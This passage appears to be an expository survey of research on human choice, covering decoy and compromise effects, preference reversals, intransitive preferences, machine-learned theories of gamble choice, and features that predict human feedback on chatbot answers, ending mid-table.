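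## Context effects: when the same options are chosen differently

Take-the-best can succeed with one set of cues and fail with another, even though the rule stays the same. When people form preferences, the rule itself may also change. People's preferences between the same two options sometimes change when a third is added, when they have less time, or when a researcher asks them to price the options instead of choosing one. If these context effects are large, part-worths estimated in one setting may be wrong in another.

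### Adding a third phone

Suppose phone A costs $300 and its camera scores 50 out of 100, phone B costs $500 and its camera scores 70, and buyers split evenly between them. The table shows how the split might change when the shop adds a third phone. The percentages are invented, but the directions of change match experimental findings.

| Third phone | Effect | Buy A | Buy B | Buy the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
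| None | – | 50 | 50 | – |
| $540, camera 68 | Attraction | 42 | 56 | 2 |
| $700, camera 90 | Compromise | 32 | 46 | 22 |
| $490, camera 69 | Similarity | 48 | 26 | 26 |

The $540 phone is a decoy. B beats it on price and camera, whereas A beats it only on price. Hardly anyone buys it, but B's share rises. The $700 phone makes B the middle option, and B gains on A. The $490 phone is nearly a copy of B, and almost all its buyers would otherwise have chosen B.

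The standard logit model with a single utility per phone can't produce any of these results, because it keeps the odds of choosing A over B fixed whatever else the shop stocks. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A model in which each buyer has fixed utilities, but utilities differ between buyers, can explain more. It easily explains the similarity effect, since buyers who care about cameras will split between B and its near copy. It can also produce the compromise row if 18% of buyers rank the $700 phone first, A second and B last, and another 4% rank the $700 phone first, B second and A last. The first ranking is odd, because it puts the middle phone last, but it is possible.

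Even this model cannot produce the result in the attraction row. In it, someone who prefers A to B still does so when a decoy appears, so a new phone can take buyers away from B but cannot add any. The rule that adding an option never raises another option's share is called regularity. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, the psychologist Duncan Luce observed that it was the only axiom of rational choice that no data had yet violated. Huber, Payne and Puto then reported a violation, the attraction effect, in 1982.

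Most of the evidence since then concerns relative shares. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three effects reliably change one option's share relative to another's. But the attraction and compromise effects raised an option's absolute share only weakly. So the evidence is strong against the idea that each option has one utility shared by everyone, but weaker against the idea that each person has their own fixed utilities.

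### How large the attraction effect is

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that the effect depends on describing options with numbers. In several experiments they kept the options the same and changed only how they presented one attribute. The table gives the share of people who chose the target, the option the decoy should help.

| Target | How people saw the attribute | Without decoy | With decoy |
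|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Chance as a number | 14% | 28% |
| 28% chance of $516 | Chance as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Chance as a number | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Chance as a shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | Picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |

Across their 38 studies, they found a significant attraction effect in four of the five that used only numbers, and in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words. They found none in the 27 studies in which people could taste, touch or see at least one attribute, or read about it without numbers. Sometimes the decoy lowered the target's share. Volvic spring water's share, for example, fell from 70% to 52% when the third option was "Duck Fart Spring Water".

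In the gambles, people chose the target about equally often in both formats when the decoy was present. Without the decoy, replacing the number with a wheel raised the target's share by 10 to 13 percentage points, even though the gambles were the same. This is also a context effect, so the results don't show that pictures make people immune to context.

Yang and Lynn's *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reported similar failures, finding only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts. Defenders of the effect replied that people must be able to see that the target beats the decoy, and that the decoy mustn't be repellent, like the mouldy orange in one of Frederick and colleagues' studies. This objection is fair for some of the 27 failures, but it also narrows the claim, because shoppers often can't tell that one product beats another on every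 attribute. In 2021 Trendl and colleagues tested choices between films and found no attraction effect.

In *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Lang (2026) adds that the critics didn't make people pay for what they chose. Real payment strengthened the attraction effect in one study Lang cites and weakened the compromise effect in two others. The evidence for context effects has the same gap. Of 460 tests in leading marketing journals, only 30 had people pay for and receive the product they chose, and only seven took place in a real shop or similar setting.

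The largest recent experiment did find the effect. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 2,293 Americans choose between consumer goods such as laptops and paper towels, in 24 combinations of format, layout and order. People chose the target significantly more often than its competitor in 23 of the combinations, and about 1.5 times as often on average. The effect was weaker with bar charts than with numbers, and weaker when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. It was stronger for two products taken from an earlier successful experiment than for three new ones. Bar charts still show exact quantities, so these results don't contradict the experiments that failed to find the effect with photos and drinks.

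The variation may arise because people rely on a comparison only when it is informative. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* argues that the attraction effect appears in proportion to how well the manipulated attribute predicts the outcome people want.

In shops the effect seems to be much smaller. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain, using customer ratings from a wine app to measure quality. They picked pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one higher-rated, and compared their sales across days and shops. When the other wines on sale were on average both more expensive and lower-rated than one of the pair, that wine's share of the pair's sales rose by one or two percentage points. The effect was far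 weaker among frequent wine buyers, who may know what they like or may judge quality differently from the app's users. Wines were not assigned to shops at random, so differences between the shops' customers could account for some of the shift.

### Choosing a gamble and putting a price on it

The way of asking can reverse a preference without any third option. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of gambles such as these:

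- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

In one pair of gambles, the safer is worth $3.95 on average and the riskier $3.94. Many students chose the safer gamble but later put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the result came from careless methods, but in 1979 they found the same reversals with real payments.

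A common explanation is that people give more weight to the prize when they have to answer in dollars. Suppose someone compares a 90% chance of $10 with a 30% chance of $30, and scores each gamble as

score = a × ln(chance) + b × ln(prize)

The safer gamble is three times as likely to win, but the riskier one has a prize three times as large. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, the safer gamble scores higher by 0.2 × ln 3 = 0.22. With a = 1 and b = 1.2, the riskier one scores higher by the same amount. A learner trained only on this person's choices would therefore predict their prices in the wrong order.

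People probably have fairly definite preferences when one option is much better or the choice is familiar, and otherwise construct them while answering. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct preferences this way, instead of looking up a value they already hold, but the evidence doesn't support the strongest form of this view. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambles had nearly equal average values, so a small change in the weights could reverse the order. No plausible change would make someone prefer a 30% chance of $3 to a 90% chance of $10. The weak effect among frequent wine buyers also suggests that experience can make preferences more stable.

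### Choosing how to choose

People may also change the rule they use to choose, not only its weights. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson proposed that people have several rules and pick one by trading off accuracy against effort. They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value, adding two numbers or comparing them. The table counts the steps in two rules, treating all steps as equally effortful and assuming no ties.

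| Task | Steps for a weighted sum | Steps for deciding on the most important attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 options, 3 attributes | 23 | 8 |
| 12 options, 8 attributes | 383 | 38 |

The weighted sum takes 15 extra steps in the small task and 345 in the large one. In 1976, Payne found that people choosing between two apartments tended to compare them fully, but those choosing among six or twelve first eliminated some after looking at very little information.

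Time pressure also favours simple rules. In simulations that Payne, Bettman and Johnson published in 1988, several heuristics were more accurate than a weighted sum cut short by a time limit, because the sum had not covered all the options. No heuristic did well in every setting. In their experiments, people with 15 seconds to decide worked faster, looked at less of the information and more often compared options one attribute at a time.

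If this account is right, a study done under one set of conditions can find a simple rule but miss how people choose between rules. Suppose someone has four strategies, and three yes/no conditions determine which one they use: whether there are many options, whether time is short and whether the display makes comparison hard. There are then eight situations and 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to assign strategies to them. By the formula used earlier for people who never make mistakes, learning the assignment at 10% error takes about 111 examples beyond those needed to learn the strategies themselves. With 20 conditions that could combine in any way, it would take 14.5 million.

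So adaptive choice is affordable to learn if few conditions matter, the learner can see them, and they all vary in its data.

### Cycles, or preferences that vary

No set of utilities can represent preferences that form a cycle, and in 1969 Amos Tversky set out to find people with such preferences. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. Someone who ignores small differences in chance will take the larger prize in every neighbouring pair. But they will notice the larger difference in chance between the first and last gambles and prefer the $4 gamble, which completes a cycle. Tversky called this decision rule a lexicographic semiorder. The priority heuristic predicts cycles for the same reason.

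*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky tested for intransitive preferences. From 18 students he selected the eight whose first answers suggested a cycle, then had each of them choose 20 times from every pair of gambles. He counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, five of the eight had significantly intransitive preferences. A 1985 reanalysis corrected an error in his statistics and found only one. Ranyard and colleagues used more accurate methods and found three.

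Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object to the standard itself. Their example is an academic adviser who picks the nearest of three meeting places. Her ranking of the places changes from day to day because her classroom does.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
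| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Suppose a person's ranking of three places changes from day to day but is transitive on any given day. She could still pick the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices would then form a cycle. Majority votes among annotators comparing AI answers can form a cycle in the same way, even if each annotator is consistent.

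Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a test that allows the ranking to vary. If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, then for any three options

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The adviser satisfies the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 violates it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though their majority choices form a consistent order. Of 107 data sets pooled across people, only four significantly violated the inequality, about as many as chance would produce. But pooling can hide a minority of people whose preferences are cyclic. The transitive model fitted at least six of Tversky's eight students.

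Ranyard and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they compared transitive models with specific intransitive ones, in Tversky's data and four replications. A model with majority cycles best explained the choices of 35% of the 116 participants, and a model that also violates the inequality above best explained those of 23%. The gambles were designed to produce cycles, so these figures are probably too high for everyday choices. *Risky decision making* also lists three replications that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern.

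Some cycles may follow from a sensible rule. Suppose three gambles each pay one of three prizes with equal chance: $2, $6 or $7 for the first, $1, $5 or $9 for the second, and $3, $4 or $8 for the third. All are worth $5 on average. The first has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than the second, and the same odds favor the second over the third and the third over the first. Anyone who picks the gamble in each pair that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports that Butler and Pogrebna studied this paradox experimentally and concluded that the cycles they saw were real intransitive preferences, not noise.

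Given the adviser's classroom, a learner can predict all her choices from one attribute, distance. Without that information, her choices look like a mixture of three rankings, and no set of utilities fits them better than a coin toss.

### What context costs a learner

Once utility depends on the menu, a learner has more numbers to estimate. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) proposes the smallest general extension of the logit model, in which each option on the menu can raise or lower the utility of each other option:

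utility of x in menu S = v(x) + Σ u(x, z)

Here v(x) is the option's own utility, u(x, z) is the amount by which the presence of z raises or lowers the utility of x, and the sum runs over the other options in S. The table compares this model with the two extremes for the eight phones in the first example and for the 181 televisions on Best Buy's website.

| Model | Numbers to estimate for n options | 8 phones | 181 televisions |
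|---|---|---|---|
| One utility per option | n − 1 | 7 | 180 |
| Utilities with pairwise pushes and pulls | n(n − 1) − 1 | 55 | 32,579 |
| Separate probabilities for every menu | (n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 | 769 | 2.7 × 10⁵⁶ |

*Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) describes a similar pairwise model as a first-order approximation to full dependence on the menu. This approximation leaves out cases where, for example, a decoy stops working once a fourth phone is added. Experiments with only three options can't reveal such cases, because the pairwise model then has five free parameters, as many as the unrestricted model, so it can fit any result.

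Most datasets are too small to estimate even 32,579 numbers, but the pushes and pulls between options probably follow a pattern that fewer numbers can describe. A low-rank version of the model gives each option a few numbers for how it affects others and a few for how others affect it, then multiplies one option's numbers by another's to get each push or pull. With two numbers of each kind, the 181 televisions need about 900 in all. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) applies this version to rankings.

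A learner needs even fewer parameters if it works with attributes. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) studies models in which the average attributes of the menu shift the weight that people give to each attribute. With d attributes, this takes d + d² parameters, or six for price and camera, regardless of the number of phones. But averages lose information. Adding the $540 decoy to phones A and B gives an average price of $447 and an average camera score of 62.7, while adding the $490 near copy gives $430 and 63. A model that uses only these averages to account for context must predict almost the same split between A and B in both cases, although the decoy helps B and the near copy hurts it.

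Comparing phones with each other avoids this problem. Based on an idea of Tversky and Itamar Simonson's, each phone's score is the total of its advantages over every rival minus twice the total of its disadvantages. A difference of $100 or ten camera points counts as one unit.

| Menu | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| With the $540 decoy | −3.2 | −1.4 |
| With the $700 phone | −6.0 | −4.0 |
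| With the $490 near copy | −3.9 | −2.1 |

One extra number, the factor of two, can produce both the attraction and the compromise effect. It works against the similarity effect, which requires buyers' tastes to differ enough that the near copy splits B's supporters. Adding one number for that spread in tastes and two for the weights of price and camera makes four, which could cover all three effects for any number of phones. Consistent with this, Hasan and colleagues cite findings that, across people, the attraction and compromise effects tend to occur together and the similarity effect is negatively related to both.

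Psychologists have more detailed models of the same kind. In one that Hasan and colleagues describe, people compare options in pairs and pay more attention to differences between similar ones, so the target's clear advantage over the decoy strongly affects the choice. These models don't account for the order of the options or whether people see numbers or bar charts, both of which changed the size of the effect. *Where are the context effects?* reports that two leading models make very different predictions once the options are arranged in new ways, and that nearly all experiments have used one specific arrangement.

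## Large choice experiments: what simple models leave unexplained

With only a few dozen questions, a researcher can't tell a simple theory of choice from a complicated one that makes nearly the same predictions. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, note that influential papers on choices between gambles used a few dozen pairs of gambles and that the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs. With that much data, flexible models predicted people's choices better than the classic theories did, although the classic theories had done better on small datasets.

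### Theories with fewer and fewer restrictions

Participants saw two gambles at a time, each with its payoffs and probabilities, and their payment depended on one of their choices. Peterson and colleagues then fitted a series of theories that start with strict assumptions and gradually drop them. The strictest, expected value, multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its utility, so a second $100 can be worth less than the first. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability with a weight:

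value of a gamble = Σ u(payoff) × w(probability)

Neural networks learned the best curves for u and w from about 9,000 pairs, rather than having their formulas chosen in advance, and the predictions were tested on the other 1,000 or so. A more general network could value each gamble in any way that didn't depend on the other gamble. The most general network took both gambles as input together and had no restrictions.

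| Model | What it allows | Pairs for which it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Any utility curve and any probability weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, with a mix that depends on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything | 84.81% |

The largest improvement came from letting the network process both gambles together. This suggests that the value people put on a gamble depends on the alternative, as with phones and their decoys. Letting the utility of a payoff depend on the payoffs in the other gamble helped a lot, while letting it depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble barely helped.

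The mixture of theories is a simpler model with the same property. One of its utility curves gives losses more weight than gains, and the other weights them equally. How much the model uses each curve depends on both gambles, mainly on their largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs vary. So most of what the unconstrained network learned can be described by a few simple rules and some conditions for switching between them.

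The ranking of the models depends on how much data they have. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory that never favours a gamble that is worse in every respect, beat the original with a few hundred pairs of gambles but did slightly worse with thousands. BEAST, a psychological model that combines expected value with four kinds of mental simulation, did best on small datasets but fell behind the unconstrained network on larger ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that theories may have stayed simple because data were scarce, which is plausible given that simple models have an advantage on small samples.

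The gain from extra complexity is still modest. The unconstrained network gets about 34 more pairs right per 1,000 than expected utility does. No model could get every pair right, because the recorded majority depends partly on chance. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), which first presented the data, reports more than 240,000 judgments on 13,000 problems, or about 18 per problem. If 55% of people prefer gamble A, a majority in a random sample of 18 will prefer B about a quarter of the time.

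### How much a theory captures and how much it rules out

To judge what a theory misses, researchers need to know how much any theory could predict. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, use a measure called completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement over a naive rule that a theory achieves:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

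They applied it to 25 lotteries with two prizes each. For each lottery, people had stated a certainty equivalent, the sure amount they considered just as good as the lottery. The naive rule predicts the lottery's expected value, and the best possible prediction is the average answer for that lottery. The squared errors were 98.32 for the naive rule, 63.75 for prospect theory and 61.87 for the best possible prediction. Prospect theory therefore achieved 34.57 of the possible 36.45 reduction in error, a completeness of 95%.

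Completeness counts only the variation that the chosen inputs could explain. Even the best possible prediction from those inputs left 63% of the naive error, because different people gave different answers to the same lottery. The theory therefore did not predict people's answers to within 5%. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that once a theory is nearly complete, better predictions require new inputs, such as facts about the person or how the lottery is presented.

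A theory can also be nearly complete just because it is flexible enough to fit anything. The version of prospect theory in this test has three parameters. One bends the utility curve, and the other two set the weight of a probability p:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

For example, with δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 5% chance gets a weight of 19%. If utility equals the dollar amount, a 5% chance of $100 is then worth $19, almost four times its expected value.

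To measure how much such a theory rules out, Fudenberg and colleagues fitted it to randomly generated certainty equivalents. They required only that each lie between the lottery's two prizes and that a better lottery never be worth less than a worse one. For each random dataset, they divided the theory's error by the naive rule's. The average of this ratio is the theory's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the theory can fit any such data and 1 if it fits them no better than the naive rule does.

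| What the theory can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility curve and both weighting parameters | 95% | 0.29 |
| Both weighting parameters | 91% | 0.49 |
| Utility curve and γ | 84% | 0.43 |
| Utility curve only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

With all three parameters, prospect theory reached 71% completeness on random answers, so its 95% on real answers is less impressive than it looks. Holding the utility curve fixed lowers completeness on real answers by only four points and makes the theory much more restrictive. The full theory also has more trouble fitting random answers about lotteries with three prizes, where its restrictiveness rises to 0.50.

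Expected utility captured only 18% of the predictable variation here, yet it came within one percentage point of prospect theory in the large experiment. These results use measures that aren't comparable, and the experiments also asked different questions. Peterson and colleagues found much less overweighting of small probabilities than most applications of prospect theory do, which they attribute partly to their wider range of problems. How much probability weighting matters therefore seems to depend on which gambles the researcher asks about.

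Researchers can run the same tests on AI systems that write their own prediction programs. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, gave the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of lotteries with their certainty equivalents and asked it to write the best prediction program it could. In one version it wrote the program immediately, and in the other it could first run code on the data for up to 20 rounds. Both versions reached 99% completeness on people's real answers. Given 100 random answers, however, the version that wrote the program immediately had a restrictiveness of 0.33, while the version that could run code had only 0.025, meaning it could fit almost anything.

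All ten of that version's programs for the real data used the family of theories that includes prospect theory, compared with only 10% of its programs for random data. This is fairly good evidence that the real answers have the structure the theory describes, although the data are public and the language model may have seen them in training. The theory doesn't need all its flexibility. In this newer test, which covers a continuous range of lotteries, fixing δ at 1 raised the three-parameter version's restrictiveness from just 0.12 to 0.58 and hardly reduced its completeness.

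Prospect theory also rules out more if its parameters must agree with earlier estimates. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), this requirement added 0.816 to the theory's restrictiveness.

### New games, new lotteries and new participants

Simple theories are nearly complete for some tasks and far from complete for others. The successes Liang lists include certainty equivalents for lotteries with two or three prizes and average cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The failures include lotteries with unknown probabilities and people's first moves in unfamiliar games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found similar shortcomings on a larger scale. Across more than 90,000 decisions in 2,400 games, a neural network predicted people's moves better than the leading theories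 did.

A theory may also do well because researchers happened to pick questions that suit it. Liang describes a test of the level-1 model, which assumes that people choose the move with the highest average payoff against an opponent who moves at random. The model predicted play in existing experiments very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to recognise games in which the model would fail, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. The model predicted play in these games badly. Another model explained people's moves better, which shows that they weren't moving at random.

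Flexible models also have trouble with new questions. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted models to certainty equivalents from some groups of participants and tested them on other groups. They divided each model's error by the lowest error any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Within a single group, the flexible methods usually predicted slightly better.

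When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had seen the same lotteries, the ranges were almost identical. The flexible methods had more trouble with new lotteries than with new people.

Results can also depend on who participates. The 9,831 pairs came from online workers, who chose less consistently than people in laboratories do. A neural network trained on an earlier laboratory dataset predicts the share of people who choose each gamble with a typical error of about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but about 16 points on the online ones. The difference is largest when one gamble is clearly better. If one gamble gives at least as high a chance of reaching every possible payoff, usually between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants choose it, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants.

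Random errors explain much of the difference between laboratory and online choices. Suppose 28% of online participants guess, and the log odds of the others' choices are 0.62 times those in the laboratory. Then 76% of online participants would choose a gamble that 95% of people choose in the laboratory. Adjusting the predictions of the network trained on laboratory data in this way reduces its typical error on the online data from 16 percentage points to 12.

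Guessing can also look like a context effect. Suppose attentive participants choose gamble A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If each gamble has a fixed value for them, the logit model implies that they choose A over C 99% of the time. If 28% of all participants guess, the recorded shares are 79%, 79% and 85%. A model that gives each gamble a single value and fits the first two shares would predict 93% for the third. An unconstrained network would learn the 85%, and its better fit would suggest that the value of A depends on the alternative, even though nobody's valuation changed.

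It isn't clear how much of the context dependence in the large experiment arose this way. Peterson and colleagues reproduced their main findings with 1,000 problems and new participants, but guessing could have had the same effect on the new data. Prospect theory did notably worse than the network on pairs with one clearly better gamble, where random errors are easiest to see. For these pairs, the mixture of theories doesn't use its curves and predicts a fixed share of choices for the better gamble.

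### Centaur

Another approach is to train one model on many kinds of experiment at once. In 2025 Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they made it by training an existing model, Llama 3.1 70B, on a collection of experiments called Psych-101. Given a written version of an experiment, Centaur predicts each response from the instructions and everything that has happened so far.

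Centaur predicts many decisions by participants whose data was not used to train it. Its developers report that it also generalises to new cover stories, altered tasks and entirely new domains, and consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

Critics mostly dispute the last claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and could probably model any data with statistical regularities, including data that didn't come from people. Centaur may therefore be nearly complete but hardly restrictive, in which case its accuracy reveals little about how people decide. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) also denies that such models are general across domains.

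The lack of a mechanism matters less for a learner used only for prediction. A very flexible model is also useful for estimating the lowest possible error when measuring completeness. Centaur's performance on tasks that differ from its training data matters more, and its accuracy in predicting new participants in familiar experiments is weak evidence about that.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Most of these models predict averages over many people. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate model to each person's moral choices. It used two studies in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. In the first, 15 people saw each patient's number of dependents, expected gain in lifespan from the transplant, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. In the second, 40 people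 saw five attributes, including time on the waiting list and obesity.

In earlier research by Keswani and others, people described making such decisions in simple steps, like asking only whether a patient had dependents, or counting the attributes in each patient's favour. Cousins and colleagues built a model that can represent these steps. It scores each attribute, adds up the scores, and compares the two patients. The scores can have thresholds or flatten out, and one attribute can change how the model scores the others.

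| Model | Accuracy in the first study | Accuracy in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic steps | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic model with one weight per attribute | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The ordinary logistic model did practically as well as the heuristic one, so these averages don't show that people used the steps they described. Most attributes had only three levels, which limits how much the two models' predictions can differ. For instance, the choices of someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents would differ from a straight-line rule mainly when comparing one dependent with two. The neural network and the tree-based methods probably did worse because they had only about 230 to 270 choices per person to learn from.

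For one participant, the heuristic model suggests a more complicated rule, in which having one dependent instead of none matters much more than having two instead of one, and extra years of life matter only if the patient has no dependents. The heuristic model predicted 78% of this person's choices and the logistic model 76%. Both figures varied by four or five points depending on how the researchers split the data, so the difference is weak evidence for the more complicated rule.

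Low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that someone's rule is complicated, as Cousins and colleagues found by simulating people with known rules. One simulated person gave a patient one point for having more life to gain than the other, one for having dependents and one for having waited more than six years, then chose by the difference in points plus random noise. The heuristic model recovered the thresholds but predicted only 76% of the choices. Noise of this size reverses the choice 16% of the time when the patients are one point apart and decides it at random when they are tied.

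Real people's inconsistency limits accuracy in the same way. If someone gives their usual answer to each question 90% of the time, no model can predict more than 90% of their answers, and two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues, who collected the kidney data, repeated six of the scenarios twice a day for ten days to measure how stable people's answers were. Cousins and colleagues left these repeats out when they fitted their models, so their accuracy figures don't show how many errors come from the model missing part of someone's rule and how many come from that person answering the same question differently at different times.

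## Human feedback on AI responses: how few factors predict it

People who chose between kidney patients saw a short list of attributes, so the researchers knew in advance what could matter. But two chatbot answers can differ in length, tone, layout, politics and many other ways, so researchers have to find the factors behind people's choices before they can count them. Recent studies have tried this with between 10 and 100 factors. These factors predict choices fairly well, but which ones a study finds depends heavily on the answers people had to choose from.

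### From pairs of answers to 32 features

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that finds the features without a predefined list. It first represents each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,536) computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result, d, represents how the two answers differ, but a reader can't interpret its individual numbers.

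They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to describe each item with a few active features and to rebuild the item from them. Here it learns 32 directions, v₁ to v₃₂, and approximates each difference as

d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

where only about four of the z values differ from zero in a typical pair. The sign of each z shows which answer has more of the feature. Suppose v₁ stands for emojis and v₂ for refusing the request. If the first answer uses emojis and the second refuses, the pair might have z₁ = 2, z₂ = −3 and zeros elsewhere. Training adjusts the directions until the rebuilt differences are close to the real ones. It makes no use of people's choices, so at this stage the features describe only how the answers vary.

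To find out what a feature means, Movva and colleagues showed a language model five pairs in which the feature was strongly active and asked for a short description. A second model then judged, for each of 300 other pairs, which answer fitted the description better. They kept the description if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test.

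Only the last step, a logistic regression, uses people's choices. It predicts which answer wins from one feature at a time and the difference in length between the answers. Length is included because people in many datasets favour longer answers whatever they contain. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowers an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Headings, lists and bold text raise it by 19 points.

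The features also overlap with the reasons people give. In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

### How much 32 features predict

Movva and colleagues measure predictions by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Given a random comparison in which people chose the first answer and another in which they chose the second, the AUC is the probability that the model predicts a higher chance of the first answer being chosen in the former. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

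Their features averaged 0.672. They also trained a reward model with three billion parameters to estimate the best achievable result, and it averaged 0.766. The table breaks these figures down by dataset. PRISM contains conversations with people from 75 countries about values and controversial topics. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The Reddit data compare human comments by their upvotes, and HH-RLHF is an early dataset on helpful and harmless answers.

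| Dataset | 32 features | All 1,536 embedding numbers | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On LMArena, a few features predict human feedback nearly as well as the reward model does. On HH-RLHF they do badly, but not mainly because there are so few of them. Even a weighted sum of all 1,536 embedding numbers closes less than a third of the gap to the reward model. These embeddings cover only the answers, so part of what the sum misses is probably how well an answer fits the question. When Movva and colleagues let the effect of an answer's embedding depend on the question, the embedding model's AUC on HH-RLHF rose from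 0.647 to 0.674.

Movva and colleagues tried between 16 and 128 features and found that using more than 32 didn't improve the AUC. But 32 is not an estimate of how many things people care about. On Community Alignment, 72 of the 128 features were distinct, compared with 24 when they used 32. The extra features describe real differences between answers that rarely affect overall accuracy. A feature that is active in 1% of pairs could decide every one of them and barely change the AUC.

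Two other choices favour a low count. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to show which answer is right. They also trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so although 32 features predict much of the feedback within one dataset, the same 32 may not work for others.

### What a dataset can measure and what people express

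A dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if the answers people choose between differ in that feature. If both answers in every pair are secular, for instance, people's choices can't reveal whether they would have liked a religious one. Movva and colleagues call the differences that occur in a dataset "measurable preferences" and the ones that predict people's choices "expressed preferences".

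PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the differences between responses depend on the researcher's choices. Annotators in both were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote several answers at once, with instructions to make their values diverse. Those answers differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice or recommend practical steps over a change of mindset. Someone who studied only PRISM might conclude that people care about neutrality and tone, and would have little chance of learning what they think of environmental advice.

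Expressed preferences also vary between datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each of five datasets. Several features made an answer more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another.

| Feature of the answer | Helps in | Hurts in |
|---|---|---|
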